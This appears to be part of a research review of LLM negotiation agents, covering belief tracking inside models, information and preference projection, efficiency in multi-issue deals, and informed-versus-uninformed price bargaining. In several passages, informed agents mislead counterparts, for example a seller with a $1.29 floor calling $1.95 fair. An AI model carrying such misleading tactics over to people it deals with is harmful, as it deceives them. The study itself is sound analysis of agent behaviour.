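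Zhang noticed that Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in one set of scenes and at most 4 in another, although the character's limits were the same. The two sets differed in their system prompts, character descriptions, questions and layout of the scene record. To find the cause, Zhang started from the prompts that worked well and swapped in the other set's features one at a time.

For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the record raised net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the layout mattered much less, but changing the character description raised net use from 9 to 68. Changing all four features together (last column of the table) had a large effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a noticeable one on two of the proprietary models. The same changes barely affected how models used speech that the character *could* hear.

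A model that behaves well with one prompt may have learned to handle that kind of prompt rather than a general rule about what others can know. A negotiation experiment that uses a single prompt template could therefore make an agent look much better or worse than another template would. The safest fix Zhang tested is to keep the hidden information out of the model's input, but a seller can't negotiate this way because it needs to know its own minimum price.

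### How models store what someone believes

Researchers have also examined what happens inside a model when it answers a false-belief question correctly. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used simple stories in which, for instance, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Their main results come from the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which works in roughly these steps:

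1. It labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance, so Bob is the first person and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and his container.
3. When a question names Bob and his container, it looks back for the place with matching labels and learns that the answer is the first drink.
4. It looks back again to fetch the word itself.

If the text says that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookup appears to bring her actions into what Bob believes.

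To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. In one pair, the correct answer was "tea" in the first story and "coffee" in the second, which received the copied state. Copying the state from the middle layers made the model answer "beer", which was wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the copied state meant "the first drink", because beer was the first drink in the second story. Copying from later layers produced "tea", since by then the model had already looked up the word.

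This is good evidence that the models weren't succeeding through superficial word associations alone. But the experiments used only stories that the models answered correctly, so they explain belief tracking only in cases where it succeeds.

A second study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), comes closer to explaining the failures. The researchers gave models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the models keep Anna's color and the real color in one general-purpose store for values, rather than in separate places. An intervention trained to change a model's answer about Anna's belief worked about 90% as well on its answer about reality.

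A separate mechanism, which Steele and colleagues call a router, acts at the end of the question and selects which of the two colors the model gives. When they copied the belief router from another example into a question that would have received the answer "red", the model always switched to "blue" and never gave the color from the other example. When they removed the router from the model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

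Models usually completed "The cup is" with the real color when the prompt had no cue such as "Anna thinks". Answering for Anna therefore depends on wording that switches the model to her view. A question about what Mira heard contains such a cue. A request to reply as Mira may contain a weaker one, in which case the model would answer with what is true. This would explain why the same model can answer questions about Mira correctly and then, when replying as her, speak as if she knew everything.

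Two other results fit this explanation. Rivière and colleagues found that late in its initial training, OLMo 2 13B did better than chance on false beliefs when the sentence began "David thinks", but worse than chance when it began "David goes to get the wine from the". Later training improved its answers to the second version. The word "thinks" can also lead to wrong answers. The model favored the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself.

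Zhang found that when models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as when they played the character. Zhang suggests that models learned this habit from fiction, where authors often tell readers what a character failed to hear or understand.

The explanation is still a guess. Steele and colleagues studied models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that completed sentences about colors, but didn't test whether the models could predict actions. Zhang didn't look inside the models. The leak might have more than one cause, especially because different models react to different parts of the prompt.

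### What a bargaining opponent adds

A rice seller is supposed to use its own floor when it chooses a price, and it doesn't speak for the buyer. A leak like the one in Zhang's scenes would matter if the seller predicted the buyer's reply by imagining what the buyer would say. The imagined buyer might object that $1.80 is far above the seller's $1.00 floor, and the seller would drop its price to $1.50. This imagined buyer would play the same role as the imaginary opponent in Madarász's model. A leak could plausibly lead to a bad price this way, but none of these tests shows that agents choose prices by imagining the other side's reply.

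The tests also make clear what the other person knows. Vicki was out of the room, and according to the record, Mira couldn't hear. The probability that either of them knows is zero, and a model can only get this wrong by contradicting the text. But a negotiator often has to estimate this probability from weak evidence, such as hints that its floor has leaked. A model could answer every question about Vicki correctly and still overestimate the chance of a leak.

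Vicki also doesn't respond to anything the model does, whereas a buyer would. Asking the model where someone will look for a violin can't show what it expects an informed buyer to do with the model's secret.

Zhang's twin scenes could be adapted to measure ρ in a negotiation. The seller would have a floor of $1.00 in one version and $1.60 in the other. In both, the buyer would have a ceiling of $2.00 and no information about the floor, and the seller would have to predict the chance that the buyer will accept $1.80. The buyer can't tell the two versions apart, so the predictions should be identical.

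A buyer who knew the floor and insisted on at least half the surplus would refuse $1.80 in the first version, where an even split means $1.50, and accept it in the second, where an even split means exactly $1.80. If U is the chance that an uninformed buyer accepts, a seller that projects predicts

- (1 − ρ) × U when its floor is $1.00;
- (1 − ρ) × U + ρ when its floor is $1.60.

The difference between the two predictions is ρ, whatever U is, so a seller that predicts 50% and 70% behaves as if ρ were 0.2. This inference holds only if the seller expects informed buyers to insist on an even split, which the experimenter can check by repeating the question with a buyer who has seen the floor. The experimenter can then ask the seller separately how likely the original buyer is to know the floor. An answer of 20% would mean the seller is projecting its information, while an answer of zero would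 mean it has the same problem as the models that spoke for Mira.

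## Negotiations over several issues with hidden priorities

Two sides that negotiate over several issues can reach a deal and still waste value, like the employer and the recruit who settled on June when both preferred May. Experimenters can measure the waste exactly by giving each agent a private table of how many points each outcome is worth to it, then using both tables to compare the actual deal with every other possible deal. They can also check whether each agent worked out the other's priorities, because the tables record them.

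### How an even split can waste value

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Agent 1 earns 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and agent 2 earns the reverse. Here are four of the possible deals:

| Deal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of A and half of B | 150 | 150 | 300 |
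| Agent 1 gets all of A, agent 2 all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Each gets 99 units of its favorite and 1 of the other | 199 | 199 | 398 |
| Agent 1 gets everything | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The even split looks fair but gives up a quarter of the 400 points. The paper predicts that language model agents will tend to settle for it, but contains only a plan for the experiment.

The table also shows that being on the Pareto frontier is different from wasting little. If agent 1 gets everything, the deal is on the frontier because any change would hurt agent 1, but it creates only 300 points. The 99-to-1 deal wastes only 2 points, even though it is off the frontier.

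*Logrolling* means giving up something you value less for something you value more. Most negotiations mix issues where this works with issues where it doesn't. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one game in which two agents divide three books, two balls and a hat. The first agent gets 2 points for each book or ball and nothing for the hat, while the second gets 6 for the hat, 2 for each ball and nothing for the books. Both gain if the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, but one can gain points on the balls only if the other loses them.

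Early tests of negotiating models often left no room for logrolling. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) used a trading game in which one agent started with 25 X and 5 Y, the other started with 5 X and 25 Y, and each tried to maximize its total number of items. No trade could increase the combined total, so the researchers scored which agent finished with more items.

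Both kinds of projection can lead to the even split. Suppose agent 1 projects its preferences and assumes that agent 2 also earns 2 points for A and 1 for B. Every division then seems worth 300 points in total, so the even split doesn't seem to waste any points.

Now suppose agent 1 projects information instead. It has no fixed idea of what agent 2 wants, but thinks agent 2 already knows that agent 1 prefers A. Agent 2 doesn't know this and proposes an even split to be safe. Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 would have proposed the swap if it preferred B, and concludes that agent 2 must want A too. This is Madarász's false antagonism, and the agents again end up with 150 points each. Since both kinds of projection lead to the same deal, researchers also have to ask the agents what they believe to tell them apart.

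### Fluent negotiations and poor deals

Li and colleagues scored the deals and also asked about beliefs. They wrote 40 scenarios, framed as job offers or supplier contracts, with five issues that each had five possible levels. A computer could score all 5⁵ = 3,125 possible packages. Each side had 100 points spread over the issues. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, like A and B above. On a third, the sides had opposite interests of equal weight. On the fourth, the *compatible issue*, both wanted the same level. The fifth mattered little to either side.

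Two model families, which the paper doesn't name, played each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They switched roles, and they negotiated both when told to describe their priorities truthfully and when allowed to misrepresent them.

The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues compared these deals with the average package that both sides would have accepted:

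| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best level chosen on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents did slightly better than chance on joint value, recovering about 15% of what a random acceptable package would lose. They did no better than chance on the other two measures.

The frontier figure understates how well the agents did. One deal out of 154 reached the frontier, but a deal as good as the 99-to-1 split would also count as a failure. *From Chats to Markets* allows a small margin around the frontier, and in its 160 tasks Claude reached it 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. The tasks also differ, so the margin may not explain the whole difference.

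The result for the compatible issue is more telling, because neither side has to give anything up to reach the best level. The agents missed that level in 76.6% of deals. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that people also overlook shared interests. A review of 32 experiments found that they do so in about one agreement in five, according to Yang and Nyarko (2026) in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. The agents' rate looks far worse, although it includes deals that were only one level short of the best.

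Deception doesn't seem to have caused the losses. Agents instructed to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value and those allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Information projection is still a possible cause, because a truthful agent can leave something unsaid if it thinks the other side already knows it.

### Swapping the reader's own table

After the negotiations, Li and colleagues had a model answer 2,880 sets of questions, called probes, about the fixed transcripts. In the basic probe, the model was given one negotiator's role and point table and judged the other side's preferences. It named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but recognized the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so an agent like this couldn't use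 its confidence to decide when to ask.

The payoff-sheet swap tested whether the model's own interests affected its answers. A negotiator given a new payoff table would find its own earlier offers puzzling, so the model instead read the transcript as a bystander with a separate stake in such deals. It answered correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when its table was inverted.

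A simple model turns this gap into a degree of preference projection. Suppose that with probability π, the reader names its own top priority, and otherwise it relies on the transcript and is right with probability a. Then its accuracy is

- (1 − π) × a + π with the matching table;
- (1 − π) × a with the inverted table.

The difference is π, so π is 0.15 and a is about 0.61. The model behaved as if it answered for itself in 15% of cases.

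This is preference projection, because the question was only about what the negotiator wanted. But the model might not have been attributing its preferences to anyone, and its answer might just reflect the largest number in its prompt. Giving it the same table labeled as a stranger's would separate the two explanations.

Other changes to the prompt had less effect. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior didn't change it. But the "senior" label raised the model's estimate of the negotiator's walk-away point by 1.10 points on a 100-point scale. The error in the estimate rose by 1.09 points, which implies that nearly all the estimates were already too high. An agent that overestimates how much the other side needs is likely to concede too much.

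Preference projection can't easily explain why agents missed the compatible issue, because a model that assumed the other side wanted what it wanted would have got that issue right. Recognition of that issue was also about equally poor with the matching table (34.1%) and the inverted one (35.3%). The model seems to have projected its own priorities among the issues onto the other side, while assuming that the two sides wanted opposite outcomes.

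### What agents thought their partners had worked out

In the probe closest to information projection, the model again took a negotiator's place and had to say what its partner believed its top priority was. It named its true top priority 68.8% of the time, but partners in the basic probe correctly identified that priority only 51.2% of the time.

This looks like the illusion of transparency that Van Boven and colleagues found in human negotiators. The estimator used for the human experiments gives ρ = (68.8 − 51.2)/(100 − 51.2), or about 0.36, but I don't think this number measures projection, for three reasons.

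One problem is that the agent had to name a single issue. Suppose an agent correctly believes that its partner has a 51% chance of naming the agent's top priority and about a 12% chance of naming each of the other four issues. The agent's best guess of its partner's answer is then always its own top priority, so an unbiased agent would give that answer 100% of the time. The 68.8% is therefore not evidence of overconfidence. To test for overconfidence, the agent would have to be asked how *likely* its partner was to know.

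The shared transcript is another possible explanation. A recruit might care most about vacation but spend most of the negotiation arguing about salary. The employer would then conclude from the transcript that the recruit cares most about salary. If the recruit answers the question about the employer's belief from the same transcript, it will also say salary, whereas a recruit that projected its private table would say vacation.

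The results fit this explanation quite well. The model's answers matched what the partner reported 72.5% of the time, whereas an agent that always assumed its partner knew its priority would have matched only 51.2%. Even if the model correctly predicted every case in which the partner was right, it must also have predicted which wrong issue the partner would name in at least 21% of all cases, which an agent that thought its priorities were obvious couldn't do.

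Finally, a single reader model answered every probe for both sides. When it predicted the partner's belief, it was largely predicting its own answer to another question about the same text, and two different models might agree less often. Its answers may also differ from the beliefs that guided the offers, because it reconstructed each negotiator's view afterward. The payoff-sheet swap has the same limitation, although its effect was between 13.8 and 17.5 points for every combination of negotiating model and role.

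A better test would combine the two probes. The experimenter could keep the transcript fixed, swap the points for two issues in the agent's own table, and ask the agent again what the partner believes. The partner has seen only the transcript, so the answer should stay the same. If the answer changed to match the new table, that would be direct evidence of information projection. The two issues would have to be ones where the agent's earlier offers made sense under both tables.

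### Knowing what the other side wants and still not gaining

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling agents what the other side wants improves their deals, as it should if poor deals result from agents misjudging each other. The agents negotiated a car sale covering ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and color. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller.

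In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's preferences. The list came with advice to demand something in return for every concession and to leave the other side just enough to accept. The researchers scored each deal from 0, an agent's walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal. They ran 100 negotiations for each condition. The scores below are averages over completed deals, except in the last column, which counts a failed negotiation as zero for both sides:

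| Who had the other's list | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal | Total, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. It also made more negotiations fail, so the average total fell when failures were counted. With another model, DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller also raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and lowered the seller's, by 0.016, but failures didn't become more common.

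The agents had taken in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs about the other side from the agents' private reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs were correct. The informed sellers' accuracy also rose, but more slowly. One informed buyer listed the seller's three most important preferences before anyone made an offer.

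Sellers mainly used what they knew to please the buyer. When they moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own top priorities. When the two sides preferred different options on issues such as the car model, interior or warranty, buyers got the option they wanted in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

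Some of this may come from the prompt, since both agents were told that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. But they were also told not to give away things they wanted without getting something back, and the sellers often did so anyway.

These results make it harder to infer a mistaken belief from a bad deal. A seller that knows what the buyer wants can still bargain badly, much as the models in *SimpleToM* correctly identified what a person was unaware of but still mispredicted what the person would do. Cosentino and colleagues didn't record whether informed sellers thought the buyer had a similar list. If they did, they might have seen little point in holding out. Information projection could therefore have contributed to the concessions, though simple agreeableness would explain them equally well.

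### Would better beliefs recover the lost value?

The best evidence that they would help comes from negotiations in which each side had the other's list. In a second experiment with the same car sale, this reduced the average distance between completed deals and the Pareto frontier by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.053. With DeepSeek-R1, the distance also fell by about a third, from 0.109 to 0.074.

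The effect on total value is less certain. With failures counted as zero, informing both Qwen agents raised the average total from 0.95 to 0.99 in the first experiment but lowered it from 1.05 to 1.01 in the second, where failures rose from 5% to 13%. The uninformed condition was the same in both experiments, yet 13% of its negotiations failed in the first and 5% in the second, so the failure rates are probably too noisy to show whether informing both agents raises or lowers the total. With DeepSeek-R1, the total rose in both experiments.

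Li and colleagues found only a weak link between accurate beliefs and better deals. The half of their negotiations with more accurate beliefs lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the other half. The difference was larger on the compatible issue, where 26.7% of deals in the more accurate half included the best level, compared with 18.8% in the other half. The researchers measured beliefs after the negotiation, so this doesn't show that accuracy improved the deals, since a clearer conversation could have improved both accuracy and the deals.

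*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) tested a more direct intervention, a method that estimates what other agents want from both the numbers in their offers and the wording of their messages. In negotiations among several agents, it led to full agreement more often than estimates based on the numbers alone or on a language model's own judgment. This supports the idea that better beliefs about other agents' preferences help, but a deal that everyone accepts can still be inefficient, and the method assumes that everyone is sincere.

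Some models already create nearly all of the possible surplus. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with several issues, and measured how much of the largest possible surplus they created. Pairs of trained business students created 87.4% on average. GPT-5 created 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. Of the 13 models, three did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse.

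This conflicts with any general claim that language model agents can't find joint gains. The results may differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because of the choice of models, since Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and mainly kept those that could reliably complete such a negotiation. GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, so the best current agents may waste even less.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether tracking the other side's wishes was enough. Before each message, an agent wrote a private summary of the offers so far and what the other side seemed to want. This significantly increased the surplus for 3 of 12 models, or 6 when the agent also wrote a plan for its next move. For Claude Opus 4.5, the summary alone made no clear difference, but the summary and plan together raised its share from 80.0% to 90.3%. Models like this one seem to have needed more help acting on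 the other side's wishes than inferring them.

Some kinds of planning do not help. When Cosentino and colleagues had agents name a concession and a demand in return before each offer, informed Qwen agents got no closer to the frontier, and their failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a higher trade-in value, and the seller then offered accessories in return for lowering the trade-in value again. Each proposal made sense alone, but the agents were undoing each other's trades. The plans in *PieArena* may have helped more because they took account of earlier offers and whether the last approach had worked.

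None of these experiments changed what an agent thought the other side *knew about it*. A list of the partner's priorities can correct preference projection, but an agent could have that list and still assume that its own priorities were obvious. To test this, an experimenter could tell half the agents that the other side hasn't seen their table. If those agents mentioned their priorities and settled the compatible issue correctly more often than the rest, information projection would account for part of the lost value.

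An experiment by Yang and Nyarko suggests that a lot of value can depend on what negotiators leave unsaid. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the negotiators' own deals almost never contained. But the result doesn't show that the negotiators had assumed the other side already knew their priorities, because GPT-4.1 may have thought of terms that neither side had considered, and people often keep quiet to protect their bargaining position.

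## Price bargaining when one agent knows more

When two agents bargain only over a price, every profitable deal creates the same surplus, so the price shows directly whether knowing more helped. In all five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, agents that knew both sides' price limits did worse than agents that knew only their own, though the extra knowledge should have helped. Projection can account for only part of this result. It seems a natural explanation because a seller that thinks the buyer knows its lowest acceptable price has a reason to ask for less.

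### The uninformed agent got the better price

The agents traded ten cheap goods such as rice, salt and soap. In each rice trial, the seller's floor was a random price between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's ceiling was a random price between $2.10 and $3.00, so a profitable price always existed. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time. Once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint of the two. If that never happened, both earned nothing.

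Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran four conditions, in which both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other's limit. An agent that didn't know the exact limit still knew the range it came from. Each model played against itself in 80 trials per condition. The table shows the average share of the surplus that an informed agent got, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

| Model | Seller, when only it is informed | Seller, when both are | Buyer, when only it is informed | Buyer, when both are |
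|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 48.1% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 43.6% | 35.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 45.5% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 49.9% | 33.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 34.5% | 56.1% |

An agent that alone knew both limits got 34% of the value on average, whether it was buying or selling. That was 12 points less than sellers got when both agents knew the limits, and 19 points less than buyers got. The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition, so the missing information changed how they split the value but caused almost none of it to be lost.

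Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, but it assumes the uninformed side knows that its opponent is informed. Here, the uninformed buyer's prompt gave the range for the seller's floor but left out the fact that the seller knew the buyer's ceiling. The buyer therefore had no particular reason to expect a tough seller, which may explain part of the departure from theory.

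### Extreme opening offers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also measured each offer by the share of the surplus it would give the agent making it. An offer of 1 claims everything, and an offer above 1 would leave the other side with a loss. Averaged over the five models, the offers were:

| Agent | Opening offer | Last offer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, both informed | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Seller, only it informed | 0.82 | 0.32 |
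| Seller, only the buyer informed | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Buyer, both informed | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Buyer, only it informed | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Buyer, only the seller informed | 1.29 | 0.64 |

Suppose the rice seller's floor is $1.65 and the buyer's ceiling is $2.55. The informed seller opens at about $2.39. The uninformed buyer bids as if the floor were near the bottom of the range and opens at about $1.39, below the seller's actual floor. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the other side's limit in 66% of trials and uninformed sellers did so in 71%, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides were informed.

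If the two agents met halfway between these openings, the price would be $1.89 and the seller would get 27% of the surplus. In completed deals, informed sellers got about 35%. The same calculation gives informed buyers 17%, but they also got about 35%. Meeting halfway therefore correctly predicts that the informed agent gets the smaller share, but overstates the disadvantage. The other agent's ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness in bargaining is often strength.

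The wording of the messages mattered less than the offers. When GPT-5.2 agents negotiated without messages, the informed seller's share of completed deals rose from 32% to 41%, but the informed buyer's share barely changed, from 43% to 44%. The uninformed side still got the larger share in both cases.

### Why projection can't explain the whole loss

The seller has the same information about the two limits whether or not the buyer is informed, so comparing these two conditions is a nearly ideal test for projection. A seller that fully projected would treat informed and uninformed buyers the same. A seller that partly projected would bargain harder with an uninformed buyer than with an informed one, but not as hard as an unbiased seller would.

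Projection could therefore keep an informed seller at the 46% that sellers averaged when both sides were informed, but it couldn't push the seller down to 34%. The estimator of ρ from the human experiments makes the same point. If an unbiased seller would earn a share of x%, with x above 46, then

ρ = (x − 34) / (x − 46),

which is greater than 1 for every such x, although ρ can't exceed 1.

The final share also depends on the uninformed buyer's tougher offers, so it doesn't isolate the seller's beliefs. The opening offers avoid this problem because both agents make them before seeing anything from the other side. If projection were the only cause, an informed seller facing an uninformed buyer would open at 0.88 or higher. Sellers opened at 0.82, and buyers in the same position opened at 0.80. The differences were small but went the same way in every model, and only the Qwen seller's was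 small enough to be due to chance.

When only the seller knew both limits, its prompt also stated that the buyer didn't know the seller's floor. But when both sides were informed, each prompt gave the other side's limit without stating what the other side knew. The condition with two informed sides is therefore an imperfect benchmark, because the seller might not have been certain that the buyer knew its floor.

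The explanation fails even allowing for the flaw. In Madarász's formula, a seller with degree of projection ρ would put the probability that the buyer knows at (1 − ρ)q + ρ in the ambiguous condition and at ρ when the prompt states that the buyer doesn't know. The second probability is never higher than the first, so a projecting seller should have been at least as tough after the explicit statement as in the ambiguous condition, but sellers became softer.

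Informed agents also tried to mislead their counterparts, which would be pointless if they thought the other side knew their limit. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a floor of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest). Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading without technically lying and 2 means only withholding information.

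This is weaker evidence against projection than it looks, because the judge didn't rate the trials in which both sides were informed. If agents make the same misleading claims to a counterpart that knows their limit, those claims are just part of how they haggle and aren't evidence of what the agents believe. Having the judge rate the transcripts of those trials too would show whether agents do this.

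The scores are also rough. A second judge, GLM 5.2, also rated informed agents as misleading on average, but one of the researchers, who rated 20 trials, gave the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 rated uninformed agents as slightly too trusting, at 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 means critical of unverifiable claims, but GLM 5.2 rated uninformed buyers just below 2 for three of the models. Even if the uninformed agents were too trusting, they still got the better price.

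About two thirds of uninformed buyers opened with a bid below the seller's floor. A seller that projected its own knowledge onto the buyer would be expected to take such a bid as bad faith, but almost every negotiation still ended in a deal.

Projection might still help explain why informed agents didn't get *more* than half, but only if they expected a counterpart that knew their limit to refuse a lopsided offer. Some models accept such offers. In *Who Should Know What?*, copies of GPT-5.1 that knew both limits played a version with one offer and one reply. In completed deals, sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. A seller that expected the buyer to accept such an offer would have no reason to ask for less, even if it was certain the buyer knew its floor.

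Other models behave differently in longer negotiations. With six messages and full information, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 divided the surplus fairly evenly, while Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of it when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. The effect of projection on the price would therefore depend on the model, even with the same ρ.

### Anchoring on the range

The simplest rival explanation is that the uninformed agent anchors its offer on the favourable end of the range it was given, which pulls the other agent toward that offer. This explains why the uninformed side gained in both roles and why most of the effect survived without messages. It also predicts that a narrower range would shrink the advantage, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't vary the range's width.

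A tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* suggests that extreme opening offers can be profitable. Five models negotiated 15,000 times, each playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and neither side knew the other's limit. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its floor on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 captured 77.0% of the surplus and closed a deal in 95.6% of the negotiations where a profitable price existed, both the highest among sellers.

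o3 may also have been better at other parts of bargaining, so the tournament doesn't prove that its high opening caused its high share. It made large concessions after opening, whereas a weaker model might open just as high and then fail to reach a deal. Still, the result shows that an extreme opening doesn't necessarily lead to fewer deals, as was also the case with the uninformed agents.

Anchoring on the other side's offer can't explain why informed agents opened slightly softer than usual, because they hadn't yet seen an offer.

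### A habit of settling

Another possibility is that training makes models too eager to agree. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an informed agent knows a mutually beneficial deal exists and settles instead of pushing for a better price. But the uninformed agent in their experiment could work this out too. A rice buyer with a ceiling of $2.55 that knows the seller's floor is at most $2.10 also knows that a profitable price exists. If that knowledge were enough to make an agent settle, the uninformed agents should have done the same.

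A better explanation is that knowing both limits lets an agent calculate the exact midpoint, which then looks like a reasonable place to settle. Some models don't do this, though. In *Who Should Know What?*, Grok 4.7 agents that knew only that a profitable price existed reached fairly balanced deals, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is an even split. When both agents knew the exact limits, the score fell to 0.17, but they reached a deal in 100% of negotiations instead of 80%.

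*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* shows how training can produce a habit of settling. The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, in negotiations against GPT-4.1. These are the results against GPT-4.1 when a profitable price existed:

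| Stage | 8B buyer's share of the surplus | 14B seller's deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 97.3% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 49.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 99.0% |

The models learned to hold out for better terms through imitation, then lost this behaviour during reinforcement learning. The part of the reward that depended on the outcome was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so only closing a deal could raise the reward. Training that favours agreeableness may have made commercial models similarly inclined to close deals, but this experiment doesn't show that.

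Habitual settling also hurts the agent that does it. In the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and got the smallest share, 24.3%. A buyer that projects might also accept high prices early because it fears that the seller will learn its ceiling. That should lead to more deals, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4%. Projection could also explain this, since a buyer that thinks the seller knows its ceiling might take a price above the ceiling as a refusal to deal. Because projection could explain either a high or a low deal rate, the tournament can't test for it.

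### Models that do profit from information

Some models can profit from information when they face a different kind of opponent. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a simulated counterpart in their benchmark, TERMS-Bench. Formulas decide the counterpart's offers, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words. The counterpart has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance that ranges from conciliatory to aggressive.

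Because the researchers know the formulas, they can calculate a nearly optimal strategy and measure how far each model falls short. They then gave the models extra information. In one version, a model received the best possible estimate of the hidden facts, calculated from the offers so far. In another, it received the facts themselves. The extra information closed this much of the gap between the model's normal profit and the calculated optimum:

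| Model | Given the best estimate | Given the true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 131% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 2% |

The 131% means that Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the calculated strategy, which is possible because that strategy is an approximation. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from an accurate estimate but a lot from certainty, while GPT-4o-mini couldn't use either.

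Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents don't reliably turn information into surplus. They mention a separate test in which the best models closed only a limited part of the gap even when they could see the hidden information. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the large gains is safer to rely on than their exact size.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also among the models that did badly when informed in the rice sale, getting 28% as a seller and 35% as a buyer. It may have done so much better in TERMS-Bench partly because it also learned the counterpart's urgency and stance. The simulated counterpart is also easier to exploit, because its new offers generally move part of the way toward its own limit, so an agent that knows the limit can wait for the offers to get close to it. In the rice sale, the opponent is a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 that doesn't know the informed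 agent's limit, opens beyond it and expects concessions in return. The model's trouble there therefore seems to depend on how its opponent behaves, which favours anchoring as an explanation over a general inability to use information.

Another result supports the idea that models are too accommodating. All 13 models earned a smaller share of the surplus, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance than when the wording was neutral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to agents conceding too much in response to friendly wording.

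In TERMS-Bench, the agent also reports its beliefs about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance as the negotiation proceeds. Adding a question about how likely the counterpart is to know the *agent's* limit would make the benchmark a test for projection, since the simulated counterpart never knows that limit.

### How much self-play matters

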